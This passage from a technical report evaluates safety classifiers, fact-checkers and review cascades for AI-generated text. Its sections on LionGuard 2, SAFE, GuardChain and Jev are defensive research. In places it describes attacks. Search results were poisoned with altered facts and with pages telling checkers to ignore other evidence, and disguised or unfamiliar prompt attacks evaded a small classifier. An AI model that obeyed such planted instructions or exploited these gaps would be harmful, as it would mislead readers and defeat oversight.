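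*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor, which also covers Chinese, Malay and some Tamil. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, makes it available to public bodies for checking what users type and what a language model writes. An existing OpenAI model first converts the text into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that reflects its meaning. A very small classifier then turns these numbers into a safe-or-unsafe score and separate scores for hate, insults, sexual content, violence, self-harm and other misconduct. Only the classifier needs training, which takes less than two minutes on an ordinary processor.

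For training, the researchers used 26,207 texts:

- 20,333 comments from Singaporean forums
- 2,098 comments that GPT-4o mini had rewritten as questions to a chatbot
- 3,776 texts from public English collections

The forum comments were the most useful training data. A classifier trained on them alone had an average F1 of 80.3%, compared with 45.3% for one trained only on the public English texts and 81.5% for one trained on both. Adding machine-translated Malay and Tamil to the Singlish comments lowered the F1 on one Tamil test from 50.9% to 23.1%. The researchers suspect that the translating model toned down the insults or got their meaning wrong.

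*Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same team, provides the main test. Its benchmark, RabakBench, has 1,341 Singlish texts, each translated into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The table combines F1 scores from both papers. Qwen3Guard is a guard model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The last row is calculated for a filter that rejects every text.

| System | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
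|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1% | 87.8% | 78.4% | 66.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7% | 86.6% | 81.6% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0% | 82.5% | 84.3% | 83.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.5% | 54.2% | 65.9% | 73.8% |
| Perspective | 37.8% | 50.5% | 24.3% | 1.0% |
| Rejecting every text | 86.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% |

A filter that rejects everything does so well because 76.6% of the texts are harmful. It catches every harmful text, and 76.6% of its rejections are correct. LionGuard 2 beat this filter by about one percentage point in Singlish and Chinese, and no system beat it in Malay or Tamil. The benchmark can show that Perspective misses most harmful Malay and Tamil text, but a high F1 score on it is almost no evidence of how a system handles acceptable text.

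The comparison also favours LionGuard 2, because the same three language models labelled both its training data and the benchmark. The classifier therefore learned to imitate the kind of labels it was later scored against. Even with this advantage, it did worse than both newer general guard models in Malay and Tamil. gpt-oss-safeguard had no special training on Singaporean text and was only given the benchmark's definitions of harm as its written policy.

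Tan and colleagues also asked native speakers to write 391 difficult cases in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. LionGuard 2 had the highest F1 of six systems in Chinese and Malay, but it classified only 41% of the Tamil cases correctly. It missed 49 of the 72 harmful Tamil cases, a figure calculated from the published accuracy and weighted F1 (an average over the safe and harmful cases).

The same calculation gives LionGuard 2's false rejections, which the researchers do not report. The model wrongly flagged 10 of the 19 safe cases in Chinese, 8 of the 27 in Malay and 15 of the 36 in Tamil, or about 40% overall.

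The researchers encouraged the native speakers to include tricky cases, such as harmless requests with dangerous-sounding words, so ordinary drafts should be easier to judge. The developers removed safe texts from the training data to catch more harmful text, and they compared systems at a threshold of 0.5. A publisher could test a higher threshold on its own labelled drafts.

The newest model in GovTech's *LionGuard 2* collection is version 2.1, from November 2025. It uses embeddings from Google's Gemini instead of OpenAI's, according to GovTech's *LionGuard* demonstration page. Tan and colleagues warn that changing the embedding model requires retraining and new tests, so the results for version 2 may not hold for 2.1. A lighter version runs its embedding model on an organisation's own computers, which avoids sending unpublished drafts to another company.

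### Passages that only some readers can follow

A passage can pass all of these guard models and still be unfair in an exam. In 2024, Stowe and five co-authors at ETS studied this problem in texts that a language model had generated for a large English exam. They looked for content that concerns only some candidates, and for content that could upset or distract candidates. Neither kind necessarily breaks a content policy. A passage about a family funeral is suitable for most magazines, but a recently bereaved candidate may find it hard to concentrate after reading it.

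The researchers trained small classifiers, sorted texts by topic and gave large language models written instructions. The best method, with the F1 of 0.79 given earlier, combined a few labelled examples with instructions that the model had helped to correct. If precision and recall were equal, about one in five flags would be wrong and about one in five problems would be missed. On texts outside the original exam, the much smaller trained and topic-based models were competitive. Topic is a useful clue to this kind of fault because a passage about the rules of baseball will favour people who know baseball, however the writer phrases it.

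Language models have improved greatly since 2024, so the score is out of date. A newer model probably has better information about what pupils in different countries have learned, but it can use that information only if someone tells it who the readers are. For example, "Flag anything a 17-year-old in Lagos, Lima or Hanoi might not know" is a more useful instruction than "Flag unfair content" because it specifies the readers' age and location.

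The later models in *Finding Words Associated with DIF* were based on test takers' answers instead of reviewers' opinions. A magazine or travel publisher has no such answers, but it could ask a few people from each main group of readers to explain a passage in their own words. This would at least reveal references they do not understand.

### Whose standard applies

A check for slurs and stereotypes needs labelled examples, and someone has to decide what counts as offensive. The usual solution is to give each text a single label. Chua and colleagues began with 50 texts that six trained people fluent in Singlish had labelled, and looked for language models that could replace them. They left out one person at a time and counted how often a model agreed with the other five at least as well as that person did. If ρ₁ is this share when the first person is left out, the model's overall score is

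(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + ρ₄ + ρ₅ + ρ₆) / 6.

The three best-performing models then labelled the whole benchmark by majority vote. Their agreement with the human consensus, corrected for chance, was between 0.68 and 0.72.

This method gives a model a higher score when it agrees with the majority. If one of the six annotators belonged to a minority and recognised an insult that the others did not, a model that also flagged it would lose points. The training data for LionGuard 2 favoured agreement even more strongly, because the researchers discarded any text on which the three models disagreed. They did this because it gave better results than a majority vote, but a classifier trained only on texts with agreed labels has seen few of the texts that people disagree about.

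Suppose two of the ten people judging the haggling remark are Hakka, and only they find it offensive. The majority label will be "acceptable", with 80% agreement. A harmless joke that two unrelated people dislike will get the same label and agreement. An organisation can tell these cases apart only if it keeps each person's verdict and relevant facts about their background. Knowing more about the writer can also change a verdict, as it did when raters learned which dialect a tweet was probably in.

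With a single label, editors can learn one set of rules, and writers can find out in advance what the rules forbid. Verdicts from small groups are also unreliable. If 30% of a community would object to a text, a panel of three randomly chosen members will have a majority against it about 22% of the time. The standard attributed to the community would depend heavily on who was on the panel.

Some organisations base their standard for hate speech on the law. Under the labelling instructions for LionGuard 2, a text is hateful only if it targets one of eight traits listed in Singapore's constitution or its guidelines on fair employment, such as race, religion, age or disability. Sexuality is not on the list, so a slur against gay people counts as an insult. A publisher that sets a lower threshold for hate than for insults would therefore treat that slur more leniently than a racial one. The instructions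 also classify factual sex education as mildly sexual content that may be unsuitable for readers under 16. A health publisher that used the classifier unchanged could have the same leaflets blocked as one whose word list contains "sex".

Applying a separate standard for each group protects minorities better but rejects more drafts. If five group checks replace the four stages in the first section, and each still wrongly rejects 3% of acceptable drafts independently of the others, the share of acceptable drafts rejected rises to about 14%. Some rules will also conflict. For example, two countries may each insist on their own name for a disputed island, and no single text can satisfy both.

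How serious this is depends on where the text will appear and how easily the publisher can replace it. A travel publisher with a separate edition for each country can apply only the local standard to each, and can use a different name for the disputed island in each edition. An international exam gives everyone the same questions, but its publisher can usually let every group veto a passage, because a passage on another topic will do just as well. The publisher of a single history textbook for several countries can do neither, because the book can't leave out every event that some readers find painful.

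A category between acceptable and unacceptable would help with such a book. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guard models on Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found that the models often fail to separate sensitive texts from clearly safe or clearly harmful ones, and that a single fixed threshold gives poor results. The publisher could automatically reject only texts that all its groups of reviewers consider unacceptable. If one group objects strongly to a text, it would go to an editor, who would see which group objected and why.

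## Automated fact-checking: Google DeepMind's SAFE and later systems

Most automated fact-checkers compare a text with sources one claim at a time. If a text contains 29 true statements and one false one, an editor cannot tell from a single verdict on the whole text which statement to change. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, is a well-known early claim-by-claim system. Later systems need far fewer searches and can be much more accurate, but they still flag so many true claims that a pipeline should not reject every flagged text.

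### One paragraph through every step

Suppose the travel publisher's festival description begins: "The Aldermere Apple Fair began in 1921. It stopped during the war and returned in 1946. Its parade is the prettiest in the county. Last year the fair drew 12,000 visitors."

A language model first splits the text into single claims. The second sentence contains two claims, so the four sentences give five. The model then rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own. "It" becomes "the Aldermere Apple Fair", "last year" becomes "in 2025", and "the war" becomes "the Second World War", which the model can infer from the fair's return in 1946. The model also drops anything that no source could confirm or refute, in this case the opinion about the parade.

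For each remaining claim, the system writes a search query and retrieves evidence. A model then labels the claim as supported by the evidence, refuted by it or neither.

| Claim, rewritten to stand alone | Evidence found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Aldermere Apple Fair began in 1921. | The town museum's history gives 1912. | Refuted |
| The Aldermere Apple Fair stopped during the Second World War. | The same history confirms it. | Supported |
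| The Aldermere Apple Fair returned in 1946. | A newspaper reported its return that year. | Supported |
| The Aldermere Apple Fair drew 12,000 visitors in 2025. | No page gives an attendance figure. | Not enough evidence |

Finally, a rule turns the verdicts into a decision on the whole text. A strict rule would reject the paragraph, but a more useful one would change 1921 to 1912 and flag the attendance figure as needing a source.

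Many systems merge "refuted" and "not enough evidence" into one category, "unsupported". This is cautious, but it gives a true but unpublished figure the same label as a false date. Invented books and references, some of which have reached print, will often get "not enough evidence", because nobody is likely to have written that they don't exist.

The order of the steps varies. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduced Claimify, a Microsoft system that first removes uncheckable content, then resolves ambiguous wording, and only then splits the sentences.

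### SAFE in 2024 and in later tests

SAFE uses a general language model and Google Search. One prompt splits each sentence into claims and another adds missing context. The model then searches five times, using earlier results to improve each new query, and collects the top three results from each search. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) count up to 13 calls for one relevant claim: two to add context and check relevance, five to write queries, five to the search engine and one for the verdict.

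SAFE's verdicts agreed strongly with those of human annotators, so Metropolitansky and Larson reused its verdict prompt in their own experiments. But human annotators may be wrong too. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. The researchers hid test claims with known answers among the rest, and had altered most of these test claims to make them false. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. After three further rounds, in which they reviewed verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable AI checkers, they reached 90.9%.

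Huang and colleagues also re-examined cases in which their checker, DeepFact-Eval, disagreed with the human labels in two older test sets. This raised its estimated accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and from 82.0% to 93.0% on *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), a set of claims from language models. The revised figures may be too high, because the researchers did not re-examine cases in which the checker and the label agreed but could both have been wrong.

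Later tests found that SAFE made serious errors, both passing unsupported claims and flagging supported ones. Zheng and colleagues ran it on two collections of long answers, and it passed 64% of the unsupported claims in one and 66% in the other. On the research reports used by Huang and colleagues, it wrongly flagged 59% of the supported claims. Huang and colleagues explain that the evidence for a research claim is often spread across a whole paper, while SAFE reads only short search excerpts and tends to label a claim "unsupported" when they contain no direct match. Searches on everyday subjects are more likely to return something that resembles the claim, which may explain why SAFE passed so many unsupported claims on those subjects.

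SAFE also produces many claims. When Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested it for *ElementCheck*, it split answers averaging 465 words into 94 claims each, about one for every five words. Many of these may not have been worth checking. In Metropolitansky and Larson's tests, SAFE extracted at least one claim from more than 93% of the sentences that people judged to contain no factual claim. Annotators for *VERISCORE* (2024), which introduced a rival system, preferred SAFE's claims in only 26 of 360 comparisons.

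### Fewer searches and closer reading

Speed was one of the first problems later developers tackled. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that older methods could take more than 100 seconds to check one text. Its system uses a single trained model to extract and judge all the claims together. EAVer groups claims about the same subject, searches only when its confidence is low, and keeps short notes on what it finds for later claims. It averaged about 3 searches per text, compared with 107 for SAFE. It also missed fewer unsupported claims, between 36% and 42% on the two collections.

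ElementCheck checks a simple sentence as a whole and the parts of a complicated one separately. If the evidence for some part is inconclusive, it writes a new claim about that part and searches again. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of this second search by applying it to every sentence with an inconclusive part, whether simple or complicated.

| Model and method | Supported sentences wrongly flagged | Unsupported sentences missed |
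|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, one search | 5.5% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4o mini, second search where needed | 11.1% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.1, second search where needed | 25.0% | 28.9% |

The second search nearly halved the misses but doubled the false flags. Replacing GPT-4o mini with the stronger GPT-5.1 again reduced misses and increased false flags. About a fifth of the sentences were unsupported, so roughly 60% of GPT-5.1's flags were false. Retrieving 20 results instead of 10 in the first search did not help. GPT-4o mini missed even more unsupported sentences, perhaps because the extra results were mostly irrelevant.

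DeepFact-Eval searches for relevant documents, reads them in full, summarises them, asks follow-up questions about details the summaries left out, and searches again if it still lacks enough evidence. Using GPT-5, it judged 87.2% of the research claims correctly, compared with 55.9% for SAFE using GPT-4.1. Most of the gain came from fewer false flags. The published precision and recall imply that DeepFact-Eval wrongly flagged 8% of supported claims, and that both systems passed about a fifth of unsupported ones. The comparison may favour DeepFact-Eval, because the specialists had revised some of the test's labels after reading its arguments.

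This close reading costs $1.16 per claim when DeepFact-Eval uses GPT-4.1, or about $35 for a text with 30 claims. Checking claims in groups of ten cuts this to about $6 but lowers accuracy from 83.4% to 76.3%. For comparison, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) paid about $7.50 per claim for three professional annotators to check a different set of texts, which would come to about $225 for 30 claims.

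Those annotators worked on JSFactCheckBench, a test that Niwa and colleagues present in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*. It is a useful outside measure because the researchers were not promoting their own fact-checker. They took 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, collected answers from 11 language models and split the answers into 1,913 claims. Each claim's label applies as of a stated date and is based on pages from an approved list of websites. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three verdicts, when the models were also given the date.

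| What the model received with the claim | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 55.7% | 59.3% |
| The passage that decides the claim | 77.6% | 76.1% |
| A long extract from the page with that passage | 71.6% | 72.6% |
| Short extracts from up to ten pages | 70.5% | 70.7% |

The setup in the last row is closest to a working fact-checker, but the models received pages chosen to include the deciding passage. A system that must find its own evidence could do worse. Some of the models' errors, though, were probably ones most people would make. The label followed a single annotator if that person found a passage that settled the claim and the other two found too little evidence.

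Both models were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supporting details. With the long extract, Sonnet 5 correctly judged 67.0% of the direct answers and 77.0% of the details. The difference for GPT-5.1 was smaller and could have been due to chance. A publisher that looks only at average accuracy could overestimate how well a checker judges the most important sentence in a text.

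### A text can match its source and still be false

All of these systems try to determine whether a claim is true. Other checkers test grounding, or whether a particular document supports the text. If the publisher supplies an old press release that dates the Aldermere fair to 1921, a grounding check will pass that date even though the fair began in 1912. It will also flag the true claim that the fair returned in 1946 if the press release doesn't mention it.

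Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, developed a grounding checker that helps an editor repair the text. For each sentence, it quotes the relevant passage from the source and gives the type of error, an explanation and a correction. It covers six types:

- a wrong action or relation, such as "the company grew" when the source only forecast growth
- a wrong person, organisation or thing
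- a wrong circumstance, such as a time or place
- a pronoun or description that points to the wrong person or thing
- a reversed link between events, such as cause and effect
- information that the source does not contain

To train the checker, the researchers had language models summarise news and encyclopedia articles faithfully and then insert errors of each type. On 519 manually checked examples made the same way, the best version averaged 92.3% accuracy across the six error types and the error-free texts, compared with 64.7% for GPT-4o, the best general model tested.

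This test favoured InFi-Check because the same procedure produced the errors in its training data and in the test. When a different language model inserted the errors, InFi-Check's accuracy fell to between 81% and 82%. On FRANK, a collection of summaries with errors that people had labelled, it scored 77.2% and the best general model scored 77.1%. On six other collections that required only a yes-or-no verdict, its average F1 was 83.7%, compared with 85.9% for GPT-5. Its main advantages over a large general model are therefore probably its structured corrections and its price, under one cent per text compared with about five cents for GPT-5.

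When InFi-Check had found the right sentence and the right type of error, another language model rated only 1% to 2% of its corrections as wrong. But the best version failed to recognise 12% of the error-free texts as error-free, so a publisher that applied its corrections automatically could damage some accurate drafts.

Grounding checks suit a publisher that writes from sources it has already verified, because the main risk is that the model adds or distorts something. If nobody has verified the sources, the publisher also needs to check whether the claims are true. For financial figures, official filings can be used for both checks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes VeriFin, a system that compares claims with filed accounts and tests the arithmetic with a logic program. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the systems it was compared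 with accepted between 6 and 92.

### Where claim-by-claim checks fail

Language models now split ordinary texts into claims quite reliably. Two researchers reviewed 410 extracted claims for *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) and found one that misstated the original and 13 that needed more context. But missing context can be hard to notice before a search. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a man who defends government regulation on a podcast about electric cars. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but if a search shows that he opposes regulation of AI or healthcare, the checker may call the claim false.

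Researchers tested four ways of extracting claims, including SAFE and Claimify, by checking each claim with and without extra context. The verdict changed for 11% to 14% of claims, depending on the method. Some of these changes may have come from differences in the search results.

Giving the checker the whole text can cause a different error. Niwa and colleagues found that one small Japanese model labelled 54% of claims "supported" when it saw each claim with the passage that decided it. When they added the original question and full answer, the share rose to 93%, apparently because the model treated the rest of the answer as evidence. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 were much less affected.

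A system can also miss a false statement if it doesn't extract that statement as a claim. In Metropolitansky and Larson's test, the claims extracted by VeriScore covered only 56% of the checkable details, compared with 88% for Claimify. Claimify is designed to set aside any sentence whose meaning it can't determine. A pipeline should send these sentences to a person, since they would otherwise go unchecked.

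Even a well-formed claim may lack good evidence. In JSFactCheckBench, annotators could neither confirm nor refute 29% of the claims, although they had several pages from approved websites to check for almost every claim. On the open web, some evidence may also be planted. In *GPE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested checkers by mixing false pages into the search results, including real articles with altered dates or drug doses and pages containing instructions to ignore all other evidence. This made the checkers less reliable. Counting how many pages agree is a poor defence, because several may have copied the same error. Earlier articles by professional fact-checkers are very useful evidence, but *Attacks by Content* (2025) points out that they may not exist for a new claim.

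A text can mislead even when every claim in it is true. Suppose arrests at the Aldermere fair doubled in 2022 and a brewery became its sponsor in 2023. A draft that omits the years and mentions the sponsorship before the arrests suggests that the sponsor caused the trouble. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) created such misleading texts by rearranging the events in 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. FactScore, which checks facts one by one, separated the accurate summaries from the misleading ones no better than chance. GPT-4o mini did better when it judged each summary as a whole, but it ranked the accurate version above the misleading one only 64% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

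Newer models may be better at this, but only if they are given the whole text. *FactReasoner* (2025) keeps some of the connections between claims by assessing them together, using the logical relations between them and the evidence. This can reveal contradictions, but it can miss true statements arranged in a misleading order, because they don't contradict each other.

Checkers that rely on what a model learned in training have trouble with recent events. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) gives the example of Chelsea's Club World Cup win in July 2025, which was too recent for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to have learned about. A search can supply the missing news, but the checker also needs to know the date for which the claim should be true. In JSFactCheckBench, 46% of the questions have answers that can change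 over time.

*Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) reports that the newest claim in AVeriTeC, a widely used test set, dates from October 2020. Current models may have been trained on the answers, so a high score on AVeriTeC is weak evidence that a system can check this week's news.

### How length affects rejection

As with stray matches in a word list, false flags become more likely as a text gets longer. If a checker wrongly flags 2% of true claims, independently, the chance of at least one flag in a sound text with n claims is

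1 − 0.98ⁿ.

If the four checkable claims in the festival paragraph are all true, a checker that wrongly flags 2% of true claims has an 8% chance of flagging at least one of them. For a sound text with 30 claims, the chance is 45%, so a pipeline that rejects any flagged text will lose almost half of such texts. To keep that loss to 5%, the pipeline would need a checker that wrongly flags no more than about 0.17% of true claims.

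The result also depends on how finely the system splits the text. Wang and colleagues found that VeriScore extracted 34 claims from the same answers that SAFE split into 94. If the system wrongly flagged 2% of correct claims, an accurate text would have a 50% chance of at least one flag with VeriScore's claims and an 85% chance with SAFE's. False flags would often occur together on claims from the same sentence, which would reduce the difference.

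In practice, the rate of false flags can be much higher than 2%. At DeepFact-Eval's rate of 8% on difficult research claims, an accurate text with 30 such claims would have a 92% chance of at least one flag. A regenerated text of the same length would have the same chance.

A pipeline can therefore treat a flag as a reason to examine one claim. At the 2% rate, an editor would examine an average of 0.6 wrongly flagged claims in a text of 30 true claims. The editor can keep a true claim that was flagged, whereas an automatic correction might replace it with a false one. If a program makes the corrections, a second check should compare each one with the evidence. An organisation that already uses people to check facts, as Duolingo does for its exam questions, could show them the flagged claims first.

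A pipeline can also reject a text only if more than a set number or share of its claims are flagged. Allowing one flag would reduce the share of sound 30-claim texts rejected from 45% to 12%, and allowing two would reduce it to 2%. But this also lets more faulty texts through. If one of the 30 claims is false and the checker catches 80% of false claims, allowing one flag would raise the chance that the text passes from 11% to 62%.

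A tolerance is therefore safer for small details than for claims that the rest of the text depends on. The publisher might accept one unconfirmed attendance figure in a long travel guide, but it should not accept an unconfirmed drug dose in a health leaflet. *Factcheck-Bench* notes that if the first claim in a text is false, the whole text may need to be removed. For example, correcting the year the Aldermere fair began won't help if the fair doesn't exist.

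## Passing on only the doubtful texts: experiments on cascades and escalation

A cascade saves money by sending only the doubtful texts to a costly check, such as an editor or a fact-checker that reads whole documents. Its errors are harder to measure than its savings, because nobody looks again at a text that the cheap check has cleared.

Recent experiments on marketing emails, chatbot prompts, social media posts and mental health conversations measured the savings, the errors or both. Some savings were large, but in two experiments a simpler arrangement did almost as well.

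### Choosing which rules to test

A bank's marketing email may have to comply with hundreds of rules, most of them irrelevant to the product it advertises. Purpura, Chen and Shinde (2026), who all work at the American bank Capital One, tested a way to skip the irrelevant rules in *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content*.

Their system first converts the email and every rule into embeddings, the lists of numbers that LionGuard 2 also uses, and ranks the rules by how similar their numbers are to the email's. A language model then tests the email against each of the k highest-ranked rules, one at a time. It writes out its reasoning and answers whether the email breaks the rule. With n rules in total, the share of tests saved is

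(n − k) / n.

The researchers had 460 rules and looked for the shortest list that would contain at least 80% of the relevant rules for 80% of the emails. Their best embedding model, which they had trained on examples of matching emails and rules, needed a list of 50 rules, which saves 89% of the tests. The same model needed 88 rules before that training, and a smaller untrained model needed 337, which saves only 27%.

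On average, the list of 50 contained 89% of the relevant rules. Suppose an email offers an account with no monthly fee for six months, and a rule requires such offers to give the date on which the fee begins. If that rule ranks 51st, the language model never tests it, and an email without the date passes however good the model is. Let r be the share of relevant rules that the search retrieves and d the share of violations that the language model detects when it has the right rule. If the two are independent, the system catches a share

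r × d

of all violations. Even a perfect language model, with d equal to 1, would miss 11%. Rules that require a warning may be especially easy to lose, because an email that omits the warning has less wording in common with the rule.

The 89% figure is probably too high. To decide which rules were relevant, the researchers had the untrained embedding model pick the 100 most similar rules for each email, and a large language model judged only those. A relevant rule outside the 100 therefore never counted as a miss. The model that picked the 100 was also an earlier version of the one being tested, so both would tend to miss the same rules.

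Checking emails against the selected rules was much less reliable. The best model, a version of Llama with 3 billion parameters, gave the right answer in 66.5% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. It caught 74% of the violations and, by calculation from the published figures, wrongly flagged 41% of the compliant cases. Combined with the search, it would catch about two-thirds of violations. If the errors were independent, an email that complied with ten relevant rules would have about a 1 in 200 chance of avoiding a false flag.

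Those results come from small models released in 2024, and a larger current model should do much better. The test cases were compliant emails that a language model had rewritten to break one rule each, and real violations may be less clear-cut. As models improve, though, a larger share of the remaining misses will come from rules that the search failed to find.

Skipping rules saves time and also avoids some false flags, since the 410 rules that the system never tests can't cause any. A publisher could keep most of these benefits and still guard against the worst misses by always testing a few rules that would have serious consequences if broken, whatever their rank. Adding ten such rules to the list of 50 would reduce the saving from 89% to 87%.

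### How wide to make the margin

GuardChain, the cascade for screening chatbot prompts described in the first section, selects texts instead of rules. Its three stages are a filter for fixed patterns, a small classifier and a larger model, in that order. The small classifier passes a prompt to the larger model if the prompt scores within a set margin of the classifier's threshold.

At a threshold of 0.5 and a margin of 0.15, only 1.9% of prompts from familiar sources reached the larger model. The developers then tried the same margin on comments, about 8% of which were toxic. The small classifier worked best on these with a threshold of 0.15, so the margin covered every score from 0.00 to 0.30. Because no score can be below zero, the classifier could reject comments but never pass them, and it sent 99.5% of the comments to the larger model.

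A margin of 0.05 would have covered only scores from 0.10 to 0.20. Compared with that setting, the wide margin raised F1 from 0.77 to 0.80 and the average processing time from 59 to 75 milliseconds.

Low thresholds are common when a fault is rare or serious. The cost rule in the first section gave a threshold of about 0.05 for a fault 20 times as bad as a false rejection. With a margin of 0.15, a publisher using that threshold would send every draft scoring below 0.20 for further checking, including nearly all the acceptable ones. Setting the two limits separately is safer, for example by accepting drafts below 0.02 and rejecting those above 0.60, after checking on labelled drafts how many errors each limit allows.

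The small classifier's confident mistakes never reach the larger model. Such mistakes were common when GuardChain's developers tested the system on 3,196 attacks from sources that were not in the classifier's training data. Without the larger model, the pattern filter and small classifier passed 2,307 of the attacks. Sending the doubtful prompts to the larger model caught 397 of these, but the other 1,910 got through.

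The published figures imply that the larger model working alone would have missed only about 80 attacks, but would have blocked about 42 of the 100 harmless prompts in the test, compared with 7 for the cascade. The larger model's F1 of 0.98 barely reflects these errors because 97% of the test prompts were attacks. A filter that blocked everything would have scored slightly higher.

On prompts from familiar sources, the small classifier alone had an F1 of 0.97, while the full cascade scored 0.91. The most likely reason is that the pattern filter blocked harmless prompts before either model could examine them.

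The developers also trained a program to select which prompts to send on, instead of using a fixed margin. On familiar prompts, it sent on about 1% and was slightly more accurate. On prompts with disguised spelling, it sent on 0.4%, and its F1 was 0.31, compared with 0.39 for a fixed margin. It had been trained on prompts that the small classifier nearly always classified correctly, so it sent on too few of the disguised ones.

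Saving money is a poor reason for a publisher to accept these misses. The developers estimated that checking a million prompts would cost $6.80 with the larger model alone and $3.58 with the cascade, if a fifth of the prompts went on to the larger model. For a publisher with 10,000 drafts a month, the cascade would save about three cents a month, or perhaps 30 cents if a draft costs ten times as much to check as a prompt. The publisher might as well run both models on everything. A cascade makes more sense when the next check is done by a person or a slow fact-checker.

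### Reviewing the answer when the question is doubtful

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, used separate upper and lower limits, and their later check examined a different text from the earlier check. They used Jev, a model that answers a yes-or-no question with a probability, to score 970 prompts for harmfulness before the prompts reached a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Of these, 720 were harmful. The other 250, such as a question about the best way to choke an opponent in judo, were safe but deliberately resembled harmful ones.

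In the main arrangement, the system blocked prompts that scored 0.9 or more and answered those below 0.3 without further checks. For scores in between, Qwen wrote an answer and Jev judged it without seeing the prompt. The system withheld answers that scored 0.5 or more. Jev judged 79 answers, for about 8% of the prompts.

The researchers used the same recorded answers and scores to work out what would have happened without the review. They also tried simpler filters that used only the prompt's score. The counts in the last two rows of the table are calculated from published percentages.

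| Arrangement | Harmful prompts answered (of 720) | Safe prompts refused (of 250) | Answers reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 527 | 3 | 0 |
| Block prompts from 0.5 | 17 | 27 | 0 |
| Block prompts from 0.9 | 47 | 4 | 0 |
| Block from 0.9, review answers from 0.3 | 40 | 10 | 79 |
| Block prompts from 0.765 | 33 | 10 | 0 |
| Block from 0.8, review answers from 0.6, with a stricter limit for answers | 28 | 10 | 29 |

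Reviewing answers reduced the harmful prompts answered from 47 to 40 but raised the safe prompts refused from 4 to 10. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how serious each error is compared with the other and on how common harmful prompts are.

The review stopped 7 in 720 harmful prompts (0.97%) from getting an answer and led to the refusal of 6 in 250 safe ones (2.4%). If p is the share of prompts that are harmful, the review does more good than harm when

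p × 0.0097 × C_harm > (1 − p) × 0.024 × C_false,

where C_harm is the cost of answering a harmful prompt and C_false the cost of refusing a safe one. In the test, 74% of the prompts were harmful, so the review was worthwhile even if an answer to a harmful prompt was slightly less bad than a needless refusal. If only 1% of prompts were harmful, it would have to be about 244 times as bad.

The trade-off would probably be better with ordinary prompts. In the test, 43 of the 250 safe prompts had their answers reviewed, but a question about the opening hours of an apple fair should score far below 0.3 and skip the review. Refusals also vary in how much harm they do, and refusing to explain to a worried parent what suicide is could do a lot.

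One of the researchers read the 13 answers that the review had blocked and judged seven harmful and six safe. The judo answer, which scored 0.80, was one of the 13. The same researcher read a random sample of 40 of Qwen's unfiltered answers to harmful prompts and judged six safe. The number of harmful prompts answered is therefore higher than the number of harmful answers.

The better comparison is with a simpler filter that refuses the same number of safe prompts. A filter that blocked every prompt scoring 0.765 or more also refused 10 safe prompts, but it answered only 33 harmful ones, compared with 40 for the review system. The researchers could reduce the review system's 40 to 28 by adjusting all its limits together. But they chose and tested these limits on the same prompts, which favours the system with more settings to adjust.

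Cognetti and Krishnamachari then chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the other 40%. Both kinds of filter answered 2.8% of the harmful prompts and refused 14% of the safe ones, although the researchers had aimed to refuse at most 10%. The best thresholds for the reviewing system left no scores in the middle, so it never reviewed an answer. The experiment used only one split of a small collection, but it gives little reason to add the extra stage. A publisher should first check how much it could gain by moving its existing threshold.

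### When to send a text to a person

A reviewer's time is expensive enough to make selection worthwhile, but a fixed margin takes no account of what a review costs. Suppose a language model has judged a text acceptable or faulty. Let q be the probability that its verdict is wrong, M the cost of a mistake and R the cost of a human review. Trusting the verdict has an expected cost of q × M. Sending the text to a person costs R, if the reviewer always gives the right verdict. Review is therefore the cheaper choice when

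q × M > R, or q > R / M.

This is related to Elkan's rule for setting a threshold. If a mistake costs $40 and a review costs $2, a person should review any text on which the model has more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they misjudge a share e of the texts they receive, each review costs R + e × M on average, and the cutoff rises to R/M + e. If reviewers misjudge 10% of the difficult texts, the publisher in the example should escalate only when the model's chance of error is above 15%.

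The rule needs an estimate of q, and a language model's own confidence is often a poor one. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a small statistical model to predict whether a larger model's moderation verdict was right. It used three kinds of evidence:

- the probabilities that the language model gave to each possible verdict, so that 55% for "yes" and 45% for "no" suggests more doubt than 98% and 2%
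- the confidence that the language model reported in its answer
- whether it had answered that the evidence was insufficient or that the policy did not cover the case

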